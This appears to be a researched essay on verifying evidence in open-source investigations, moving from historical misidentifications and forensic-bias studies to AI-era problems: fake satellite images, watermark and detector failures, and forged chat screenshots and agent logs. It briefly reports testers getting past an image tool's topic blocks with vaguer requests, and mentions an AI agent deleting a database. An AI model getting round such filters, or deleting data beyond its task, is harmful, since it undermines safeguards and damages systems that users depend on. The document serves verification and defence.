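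The investigators had other reasons for suspicion. Khan had corresponded with a Syrian official, and in 2007 Israel had bombed a different Syrian site that the IAEA later judged to be a nearly finished reactor. But nobody had found any sign of centrifuges at Hasakah. The allegation concerned the complex's original purpose, and the Associated Press (2011), which broke the story, said that the complex now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant.

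Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog Arms Control Wonk, found the factory's website and published what he knew. Lewis (2011) asked whether the construction date fitted the company's history and whether the buildings had features that suggested another use. Paul-Anton Krüger, a German reporter, noticed makers' logos on the machines in the website's photographs and started making phone calls. Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) describes how Krüger reached Jürgen Grobe, the East German engineer who had supervised the construction from 1981 to 1984. Grobe described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The three smaller buildings were warehouses for cotton, polyester and the finished product.

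Lewis then found a blurry Landsat satellite image from May 1984 that showed the factory already in place. Khan's first documented approach to any foreign customer was in January 1984, almost three years after Grobe started work.

The resemblance was weak evidence because many factories have a large hall and a few storage buildings, and shaded parking is common in hot countries. The investigators had also searched for a match. If one factory in 300 resembled the plans that closely by chance, a search of 300 unconnected factories would find at least one about 63% of the time. Epoch AI reasoned similarly when it used a newspaper report and a familiar layout to find Amazon's site in Mississippi. Its conclusion was safer because Amazon uses the same building design at several sites.

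### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American intelligence analysts believed about 15,000 North Koreans were building an underground reactor or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* also reported that national security officials had reached no conclusion. Satellite images showed tunnels and pipelines at the suspected site, Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, suspicion deepened because the military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was working there too. Some analysts thought the heaps of excavated soil implied enough room for a reactor, and that nearby dams could supply cooling water.

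Others interpreted the same signs differently. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998) recorded that experts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tunnels might have an industrial or military purpose unrelated to the nuclear programme. Quinones, in *North Korea’s Underground Construction*, pointed out that North Korea put many kinds of facility underground, and wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions. But the claims became more specific without better evidence. By October, a South Korean opposition politician was predicting enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

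A team of 14 Americans visited the site in May 1999 and measured every underground area. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the US government's statement that almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The government concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and was the wrong size and layout for a plutonium reactor. Investigators can use soil heaps to estimate how much rock came out of a mountain, but they can't tell from them what shape the space inside is.

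The visiting team couldn't establish what North Korea had meant to build. A State Department spokesman said work at the site hadn't progressed far enough for him to expect any relevant equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). FAS's *Kumchangni* notes the official finding that the site could support a nuclear facility after substantial modifications. A second visit in 2000 confirmed the first team's findings, but the tunnels' purpose is still unclear.

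### The wrong man in Boston

Mistakes about people can do harm much faster. On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI published grainy pictures of two suspects. Within hours, a former classmate wrote on Twitter that one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month. Reddit users took up the idea, and amateur investigators used an animation tool to highlight similarities between the faces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013). The newspaper counted at least four innocent people who came under suspicion that week.

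Then, at 2:43 a.m., someone falsely posted that Boston police had named Tripathi. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, found that false tweets about him rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690. (Their paper gives the time of the post as 2:43 p.m., but its own timeline shows that it was a.m.) The FBI identified the real suspects about four hours after the post. Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing.

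The pictures were authentic, and Tripathi may well have looked like the suspect. But thousands of young men would have looked similar in a grainy photograph. The sleuths noticed Tripathi because his disappearance was already in the news, though being missing did not make him much more likely to be a bomber.

### Real footage of something else

Starbird and colleagues also studied a rumour about an eight-year-old spectator who had died in the bombing. A Twitter user posted a photograph of a girl in a race and said she was the victim, killed while running the marathon. Mehandru and Koenig call this kind of reuse misattribution. It requires only a caption, with no editing, and an honest person can make the same mistake by misremembering where a clip came from.

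Footage can also come from the right city on the right evening and still show a different event. On 17 October 2023 an explosion killed many people at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket, and its military shared a video of a mid-air explosion as evidence. Middle East Eye's *Human Rights Watch calls for impartial investigation into al-Ahli hospital blast* reports that the *New York Times* later found the video showed a missile that was launched from Israel and exploded at least 3.2 kilometres from the hospital. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks, put the distance at 5.7 kilometres and thought the missile was probably an Israeli interceptor.

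This finding removed one argument for a misfired rocket, but it didn't show that Israel had hit the hospital.

The *Times* had made an error of its own on the first day. Its headline said that an Israeli airstrike had killed 500 people and attributed the claim to the Palestinian health ministry, but naming a source doesn't tell readers whether anyone has checked the claim. Nieman Lab (2023) found that the paper published its first live post about a strike only three minutes before one on the Israeli military's response. Six days later, Poynter (2023) reported, the editors acknowledged that the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and hadn't made clear that nobody could immediately verify them.

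The evidence now favours a misfired rocket but does not prove it. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that an apparent rocket-propelled munition, of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use, had hit the hospital grounds, but called for further investigation into who launched it. Its conclusion relied partly on the sound in a video filmed 160 metres away. According to JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023), Forensic Architecture and two other groups used audio to argue that the munition came from the east. The Palestinian rocket barrage that Human Rights Watch cited, however, began to the southwest.

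Fragments of the munition might settle the dispute, but nobody had released any by the time Human Rights Watch published its report. The Conversation noted that no independent expert had examined the scene. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Gaza's health ministry counted 471, while VOA reports that American intelligence put the toll at the low end of a range from 100 to 300.

### What experiments show about bias

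In a 2021 study, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested whether irrelevant information influences digital forensic examiners, who search computers for evidence. They gave 53 examiners the same file from a work computer and the same scenario, a leak of confidential information. The examiners came from eight countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. Some also received information about the suspect. Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 relevant traces, such as emails and chats, each examiner found.

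| What the examiners learned about the suspect | Traces found |
|---|---|
| Information suggesting innocence | Fewest |
| Nothing | More than the innocence group |
| The suspect had confessed | About the same as those who learned nothing |
| The suspect had sided with workers in a pay dispute | Most |

Oddly, a hint of a motive had more effect than a confession. Forensic Magazine attributes this to the hint's ambiguity. Each group had only about 13 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact pattern.

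The disagreement within each group is at least as worrying. None of the examiners found all 11 traces, and two thirds found between five and eight. The best group scored 0.51 on the researchers' measure of consistency, where a score below 0.667 counts as inadequate. Examiners would therefore still find different things in the same file even if all irrelevant information were removed.

Similar effects appear in forensics. In an early experiment, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that showed confirmation bias. But the Open University's *current research into the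 impact of bias on crime scene forensics* notes that some studies of forensic bias were very small, lacked a control group or didn't measure accuracy, and that a biased examiner can still be right.

Investigators can't ignore all context, so they need a way to decide what belongs in each judgement. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* uses a definition from probability. Context is relevant to examining a piece of evidence if it changes how likely that evidence would be under one of the competing explanations:

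P(evidence | explanation, context) ≠ P(evidence | explanation)

At Hasakah, a note that the satellite had photographed the site at an angle would have been relevant to comparing the layouts. The newspaper's allegation was irrelevant to that comparison because it didn't change how closely an ordinary textile mill would resemble Khan's plans. The allegation was relevant to the overall probability of a secret programme, but if it also made the match look closer than it was, the investigators counted it twice.

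### What never reaches the investigator

An investigator may interpret every available video correctly and still get a distorted picture, because the available videos aren't a fair sample. An investigator finds a video only if somebody filmed the event and posted the footage, the post is still online, and the search is in the right language. Articles of War calls unequal access to the internet "access bias", and adds that search results depend on the user's location and earlier searches.

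Small differences at each stage multiply. In this invented example, a city and a rural district each suffer 100 airstrikes:

| Stage | City | Rural district |
|---|---|---|
| Someone films the strike | 80% | 30% |
| That person posts the video publicly | 80% | 50% |
| The investigator searches in the language of the post | 90% | 50% |
| The video is still online | 90% | 70% |
| Strikes the investigator finds | 52 | 5 |

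The investigator would think the city had suffered ten times as many strikes. Collecting more videos in the same way wouldn't help, but satellite images or hospital records might, because they don't depend on someone filming with a phone.

Investigators also choose which cases to pursue. The team behind the Kafr Nabl complaint looked for an attack with strong evidence and no military target nearby. This was sensible for a legal case, but cases chosen this way can't show what share of all strikes on hospitals were deliberate.

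### Counting one source twice

Suppose an investigator thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then reads a report that would be five times likelier to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true

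A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The investigator turns odds back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.25 | 20% |
| One report | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 56% |
| Two independent reports | 1.25 × 5 = 6.25 | 86% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 1.25 | 56% |

If one report is original and two are copies, an investigator who treated all three as independent would reach 97%. Many reports are only partly independent. If the second reporter read the first report but also made a few checks, the second report might only double the odds, raising the probability from 56% to 71%.

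Copies are often hard to recognise. In Boston, seven minutes after the false post about Tripathi, another account repeated it almost word for word but added that the names came from the police scanner. A reader could easily have taken this for confirmation. In the Hasakah case, the IAEA had two sets of Khan's plans, one from a Swiss investigation and one from Libya. The second set was good evidence that the plans were genuine, but no evidence that Syria had used them.

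Sources that start out independent can also influence each other. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes research in which witnesses stopped supporting an innocent suspect's alibi after hearing that the suspect had confessed. An investigator who tells one witness what another said may cause that witness to withdraw corroboration.

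### Which safeguards work?

Investigators can write down several explanations at the start and look for evidence that would distinguish them. At Hasakah, the large hall fitted both a textile mill and an enrichment plant, so studying it more closely helped little, but the construction date told the two apart. People seem to need a reminder to consider other explanations. In tests for a doctoral thesis by Ivar Fahsing, every group of detectives tended to favour explanations involving a crime over an accident, illness or voluntary departure, according to idw, a science news service. Articles of War recommends testing several hypotheses but gives no evidence that this reduces errors.

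A second reviewer is most useful if the investigator withholds the first reviewer's answer. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a related method in which experts study the evidence before they receive any context. The evidence that a second review helps is mostly indirect. If each of Sunde and Dror's examiners had a 55% chance of finding any given trace, two working independently would together find about 80% of the traces. The real gain would be smaller because both would tend to miss the same difficult traces. Reviewers also disagree for reasons other than bias. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that examiners sometimes change their own decisions even without biasing information.

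Publishing the reasoning worked very well at Hasakah. Lewis argues that the rumour had already influenced officials in private, where nobody could challenge it, and that publication led to a firm answer within weeks. The amateurs in Boston also published their reasoning, but it made things worse. They were naming a private person during a manhunt, which is much riskier than publishing doubts about a building because a mistake can do serious harm before anyone corrects it.

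Stating confidence helps readers revise their views later. Two days after the al-Ahli explosion, the military analyst Justin Bronk told BBC News that the evidence looked like a failed rocket, but that it was difficult to be sure so early (*What video, pictures and other evidence tell us about Al-Ahli hospital blast*, 2023). Analysts who give percentages can also check them against later evidence. Of 50 findings stated with 80% confidence, about 40 should turn out to be right.

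Corrections don't reliably undo an error. Starbird and colleagues counted 90,668 tweets spreading the false story about the girl and 2,046 correcting it, a ratio of 44 to 1, and the story continued to circulate at a low level after the corrections had stopped. For the rumour about Tripathi, the ratio was about 5 to 1, and corrections were overtaking the rumour even before the FBI named the real suspects. The World (2016) reproduces Reddit's public apology to his family.

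### The likeliest errors with AI claims

Investigators' most likely mistake is probably misreading what they see. IAEA experts misjudged a cotton mill even though they specialised in nuclear sites. Far fewer people have learned to recognise the equipment at an AI data center, and even specialists can confuse two machines with large fans, as Epoch AI did with the cooling at Fairwater.

Agents' logs may be even harder to interpret. A command that deletes a database looks much the same in a test environment as on a company's live server, and the agent's explanation of it may be wrong. Police forces already have a similar problem with ordinary digital evidence. One participant interviewed for *A Ronin Without a Master* described extracted files as a "data dump to people who don't understand what it means". Context outside the file can matter just as much, as it did when readers mistook PromptLock,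 a university prototype, for criminal malware.

Double counting is another serious risk, because so much of the evidence about an AI incident comes from the developer. A company's blog post can lead to ten news stories, a database entry and several expert comments, all based on the same unpublished logs. Selection bias also makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. Anthropic's release of the mlflow-ui transcript gave critics far more to find than a one-paragraph statement would have.

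Investigators are more likely to misidentify a company or a piece of software than a face. For example, two security firms picked the wrong package in the search for Claude's malware. Pictures of data centers should be misdated less often, because satellite operators record when they took each image.

We can only learn how often analysts make these mistakes by testing them on cases where the answer is known. Sunde and Dror suggest slipping fake cases into examiners' normal work. A tester could mix images of known AI data centers with images of warehouses and cryptocurrency mines, then ask analysts to identify each site and estimate its power. A tester could also stage incidents involving agents, remove or alter a few entries in the agents' logs, and see which analysts notice.

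## How far do synthetic images, video and text undermine the evidence?

Experts misread genuine satellite images of Hasakah and Kumchang-ri, and false ones have since become easy to make. On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let anyone generate a realistic scene at a real location by typing a description. Within hours, researchers had used it to make fake images of bomb craters, nuclear plants and crowds of refugees. Google withdrew the feature the next day.

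### A day of fakes in Google Earth

Google Earth's Nano Banana feature let users zoom in on a place, click "create image" and type a request. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), which announced the feature, suggested showing a class Pompeii before the eruption, or showing clients a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo. A user could just as easily have put a finished data center on a bare field in Mississippi. According to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, the image model started from Google's real pictures of the spot and matched their light, angle and colours.

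Henk van Ess, the Dutch researcher who first wrote about the danger of Google's AI satellite image tool, asked it for images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. He says in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that the tool refused none of his requests. NPR's reporter used it to make images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. Google had said that it blocked harmful topics, but BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that slightly vaguer requests got through. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda put an image of an invented Russian missile silo next to an image of a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

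These were demonstrations, but there were early signs of misuse. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) quotes GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies war footage, as saying people were already inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools. After a strike like the one at Minab, a false label like that could change who seems to be at fault.

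Google's main defence was that every generated image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that anyone could check for with its Gemini chatbot or Lens search tool. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that the company also said the images never appeared in the map that other users see. Keeping them off that map offered little reassurance, because people spread fakes as screenshots.

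The watermark check also failed in practice. BOOM reports that van Ess ran his fakes through a Google verification tool, which found no SynthID watermark, and that BBC Verify got Gemini to call its own fakes real. It isn't clear why, but the images may have lost the watermark before they were checked, or the software may have misreported the result.

Google withdrew the feature, calling this a pause while it worked on "stronger guardrails". Forgers still have other tools. In 2021, Ars Technica's *Deepfake maps could really mess with your sense of the world* described a study that used AI to add nonexistent buildings to satellite images of Seattle.

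### Why a matching location isn't enough

The fake *Tehran Times* image of March 2026 presented a US naval base in Bahrain as a site in Qatar. It was a genuine Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025 with AI-generated damage added. Geolocation exposed the false caption, but if the location had been given correctly as Bahrain, every road and roof would have matched, because they were real. Geolocation can confirm which base a picture shows without establishing whether it was bombed.

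The parked cars were a much better clue, because the forger had left them exactly where they were more than a year earlier. An investigator can check for this by searching dated images of a site for one with cars, ships, clouds and shadows in the same places. A match means that somebody reused the old picture. Shadows can help even if the forger removes the cars, since the generated parts copy the light in the original. For example, a picture supposedly taken in June would be suspicious if a 20-metre building in Mississippi had a 34-metre shadow at 10:30 in the morning. But a careful forger would start from a picture taken in the right season, so finding no problem doesn't prove that the image is genuine.

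A second fake image from the war supposedly showed that Israeli and American jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. According to a report by the news agency AFP in Taipei Times (2026), the picture had gibberish coordinates, and AFP found a SynthID watermark in it. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide from a company that runs an online map library, recommends checking the scale. In one example, a 19-metre F-4 fighter looks bigger than a building. Other warning signs in the guide are a missing satellite company name and rubble that appears sharper than a commercial satellite could show.

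Such clues mostly catch careless forgers. Small changes are harder to see, and DW quotes an expert warning that "most likely nobody will notice" one in a satellite image. Adding ten gas turbines to a row of 15, or erasing 20 from a row of 35, would change the answer to a permit question without making the image look dramatic.

### What a watermark can show

A watermark is a pattern that an AI tool puts into its output and a detector can later recognise. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, gives the example of images in which twenty pixels in fixed positions always share a colour. Nobody would notice, because photographs are full of small variations. Platforms can easily strip out Content Credentials because they are usually stored alongside the picture, but the SynthID watermark is in the picture itself. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters,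 notes that heavy compression, filters or editing can still make SynthID hard to detect.

Finding a watermark such as Google's SynthID is strong evidence that someone used AI. In July 2026 a picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media until the fact-checkers at Snopes found SynthID in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). A missing watermark is only weak evidence that content is authentic, since a forger could have used a tool that doesn't add one.

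More companies now use SynthID. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026). InfoQ (2026) lists Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs as other adopters. Google opened its detector to the general public on 7 October, and Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* that it covers more than Google's own tools. These changes help with casual fakes, but a forger who knows about SynthID can choose a model without it or use an ordinary photo editor.

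The detector can also be wrong. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. The first answer was that Google's AI tools had altered it, but the third was that they hadn't made it.

Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a pattern behind similar contradictions. He used a pair of photographs and a pair of videos, with one real and one AI-generated file in each pair. In each of four chats, he asked Gemini about one file and then about its counterpart. Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file every time, so it reported two genuine files as AI-generated and two AI-generated files as clean. Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, so that fault shouldn't explain what happened with Google Earth two weeks later.

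In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. The denials could be wrong, for example if someone used an AI tool to tidy up a photograph without thinking of it as AI editing. But a detector is much less useful for spotting fakes if it also flags real photographs.

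The label covers editing as well as generation, so it can also be used to discredit genuine images. Suppose a resident photographs smoke over a data center. Someone else could make a trivial edit to the photo with a Google tool and repost it. The copy would correctly test positive for SynthID, and many people would conclude that there had never been any smoke.

### How good are the detectors?

Other detectors work without a watermark by looking for traces that image generators leave behind, such as unusual noise or small errors in the pixels. They learn these traces from examples, so they can do badly on material unlike those examples. Two researchers at WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, point out that most detectors were built to find manipulated faces, not landscapes, smoke or satellite images (anlen and Gregory, *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why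 Tech Firms Must Listen to Outside Experts*, 2026).

The Google Earth fakes exposed this weakness. When van Ess posted a screen recording of his fake, a popular detector gave it a 0.8% likelihood of being AI-generated, according to Tech Brew. BOOM reports that the detection company Hive scored one of the fakes at 1% for AI-generated video and 0% for deepfakes. These may well be two reports of the same test. An investigator who read such a score as the probability that the picture was fake would have been badly misled.

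Indicator looked at 13 companies whose tools generate images, video or audio. The law now requires some of these companies to offer a way of detecting their tools' output. Seven of the 13 didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified all the test material.

None of these tests is large enough to give a reliable error rate. Five false alarms, for example, mean little without the number of real images that the detector got right. An investigator needs both the share of fakes that a detector catches and the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, and also needs some idea of how common fakes are:

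share of flagged items that are fake = fakes flagged / (fakes flagged + real items flagged)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real images. It will flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real images. Only 90 of the 585 flagged images, or about 15%, are fake.

| Share of images that are fake | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Share of flagged images that are fake |
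|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The same detector is therefore far more useful on a few images that already look doubtful than on everything posted about a war. But a clean result becomes less reassuring as fakes become more common. If half the images checked are fake, almost one in ten of those the detector clears will be fake.

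A detector's reliability also depends on the kind of image. If it caught only 10% of fake satellite pictures, with the same false-alarm rate, just 2% of the images it flagged in the first row would be fake. Running a second detector would help if it made different mistakes. With the original 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, an image in that row flagged by two fully independent detectors would have a 77% chance of being fake. Two detectors trained on similar pictures of faces will probably miss the same fake satellite images, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

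### Getting a second picture

A better way to test a suspicious satellite image is to compare it with one the forger had no chance to alter. If a picture shows a new data center in a field, another operator's satellite should show it too. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show the roof, but not turbines or cooling fans. A sharp, recent image is expensive for a volunteer, but buying one is better than publishing a false accusation about a company.

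The date of the second picture matters more for some objects than others. A building will still be there next month, so a later image can confirm it. Turbines on trailers may have been moved by then, and if no satellite photographed the site while they were there, an investigator can't get that image afterward.

Investigators can check satellite pictures against dated archives. In 2015 Bellingcat compared pictures that the Russian defence ministry had released after the MH17 shootdown with dated images in Google Earth, and showed that the ministry's were false. "Dated is the whole trick", van Ess writes of Google's archive, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran*. He worries that the fakes now come from the same place as the reference images. Investigators can partly deal with this by opening the location in Google Earth themselves and recording the image's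 date, rather than accepting anyone else's screenshot.

Map providers sometimes alter their own images, too. Strick compared three views of a military area at Yongsan in Seoul. The Korean service Naver had covered it with copied forest, Google Earth had blurred it, and Esri's archive showed buildings and roads. An investigator who compared only Naver and Google Earth would have learned that someone wanted to hide something, but not what was there.

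During the war with Iran, a second satellite image for comparison was often unavailable. Soar Atlas wrote in March 2026 that Planet and Vantor, two of the largest satellite companies, had paused deliveries for many parts of the Middle East. Iranian media then published a satellite image of a large crater at Al Dhafra, an airbase in the United Arab Emirates, and many people thought it was fake. Soar Atlas compared it with images from the European company Airbus and found the same damage. Soar Atlas benefits from presenting itself as a trusted source, but it published its own image of the base, so readers could look for the crater themselves.

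Critics quoted by The Decoder say that such restrictions could hide attacks on American bases and shape what the public believes about the war. The restrictions could also affect AI investigations. Khazna's data center at Ajman is in the same country as Al Dhafra, so anyone checking its progress that month might have had trouble buying a sharp image. A few weeks' delay would do little harm there because construction is slow, but it would do much more harm to an investigation of a strike on a data center, because workers might clear away the damage before images became available.

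### Screenshots, logs and internal documents

Much of the evidence about AI systems is text, and forging text takes even less equipment.

| Evidence | What a forger needs | Possible second sources |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of a data center | A real picture of the site and an image generator | Another satellite company, free images, neighbours |
| Video of turbines running | A video generator, or an old clip with a new caption | A thermal drone, other residents, operating records |
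| Screenshot of a chat | A web browser | The user's account or the developer's logs, and sometimes nothing |
| Log of an agent's commands | A text editor or a language model | Public software records, the victim's logs |
| Internal company memo | A word processor and some knowledge of the company | The company, another employee, a court or regulator |

Anyone can fake a chat for free by editing the page in a browser and then taking a screenshot. A detector for AI-generated images wouldn't help, because the picture is a genuine screenshot of an altered page.

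Detecting AI-written text doesn't help much either, because the chatbot's half of a real conversation is AI-written anyway. Text is also hard to watermark because, as Goedecke explains, readers can see almost any change to a sentence, unlike a change to a few pixels. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic use tricks with Unicode, the system of codes for characters, but a screenshot would lose those codes. In October 2026, OpenAI extended its work on marking AI content to text in the European Union to comply with the AI Act. Even a watermark that survived would show only that the model had produced the words, not what the user had asked for.

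A screenshot of a conversation should count for very little until the user provides stronger evidence, such as a share link or access to the account. If the user has deleted the conversation and the developer won't comment, there may be no way to find out whether the screenshot is genuine.

Logs are easier to check if they mention events outside the user's computer. The transcript of the mlflow-ui incident, for example, includes uploads that PyPI recorded separately. A forger would have struggled to get the upload times right before those records were known, but anyone could now write a false log that matched every public detail of the incident. An investigator should therefore ask when the earliest copy of a log appeared, and give more weight to details in it that became public only after that date.

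A forged memo may contain nothing that an outsider can check. A language model can imitate a company's style, and emails published in lawsuits provide examples to copy. Unlike a printout or screenshot, a complete leaked email file may include a DKIM signature, which the sender's mail server adds automatically. An investigator can test the signature with a key that the company publishes, though companies change their keys and old ones may be gone.

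Otherwise the investigator usually has to ask the company. A company has little reason to confirm a damaging forgery, so a document it confirms is almost certainly real. A denial is less informative. Suppose a damaging memo is equally likely to be real or forged, and the company would deny every forged memo and half of the real ones. A denial would then raise the chance that the memo is forged from 50% to 67%. Testimony from a second employee who saw the memo at the time would be better evidence than the denial, provided the employee hadn't just read about it in the news.

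### Dismissing real evidence

The possibility of fakes also gives people an excuse to reject real evidence, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". In their work on the Iran war, anlen and Gregory found that people dismissed genuine evidence as AI-generated, used fake images to illustrate real events, and published technical-looking analyses to discredit accurate reporting. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that he expects governments to claim more often that real satellite images are fake.

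These observations are good evidence that people use the tactic, but they don't measure how often it persuades anyone. Measuring that would require showing people the same genuine evidence with and without a claim that it was fake. The Al Dhafra case shows that the public can doubt a real image, but many readers had good reason to distrust war pictures in the Iranian press.

Imperfect detectors make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Suppose an investigator publishes 40 genuine photographs of a company's data center, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of real images. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that it flags at least one photograph (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The company could publish that result and omit the others. Readers would need to know how many of the 40 the detector had cleared, but a second photograph of whatever the flagged one shows would help them more.

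Exposing a fake can also lead an investigator to a false conclusion. An investigator who debunked the Bahrain picture and concluded that Iran had missed the base would have been wrong, because the base was damaged, though not in the way the picture showed. Similarly, a forged transcript of an agent deleting a database doesn't show that the agent never deleted one.

AI developers can also dismiss evidence as fake, and they can often prove their case more easily than a government can. If the user agrees, a developer that disputes a transcript may be able to look up the account and show that the conversation never took place. A developer that only says transcripts are easy to fake gives the investigator no new information.

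### When the investigator adds the false details

Investigators can also create synthetic evidence by accident. AI upscaling programs sharpen a blurry picture by estimating the missing detail. Soar Atlas describes a genuine Vantor image of a burning ship that someone had sharpened and coloured with such a program before uploading it. The program had removed the haze, given the rubble crisp edges and made the fire bigger. The new version also carried another company's watermark instead of Vantor's. In another upscaled image, a single damaged roof had vertical lines on one side and horizontal lines on the other.

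An error like that would be serious at a data center, where analysts count fans to estimate power. If a cooling unit has eight fans and the program draws ten, the estimate will be about a quarter too high. The invented fans would be sharper than the real ones, and so look more convincing. Analysts should count from the original image and record "unclear" if they can't see the fans.

Asking an AI tool what a picture shows has similar risks. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* found four cases in which the AI summary repeated a false claim from social media that Full Fact had already debunked. The summaries also changed from one search to the next. Google said the summaries drew on web pages and posts that contained the false information and that the search had matched to the pictures. An investigator who searched for a viral picture of a data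 center on fire could get a summary that paraphrased the viral caption, and mistake it for a second source.
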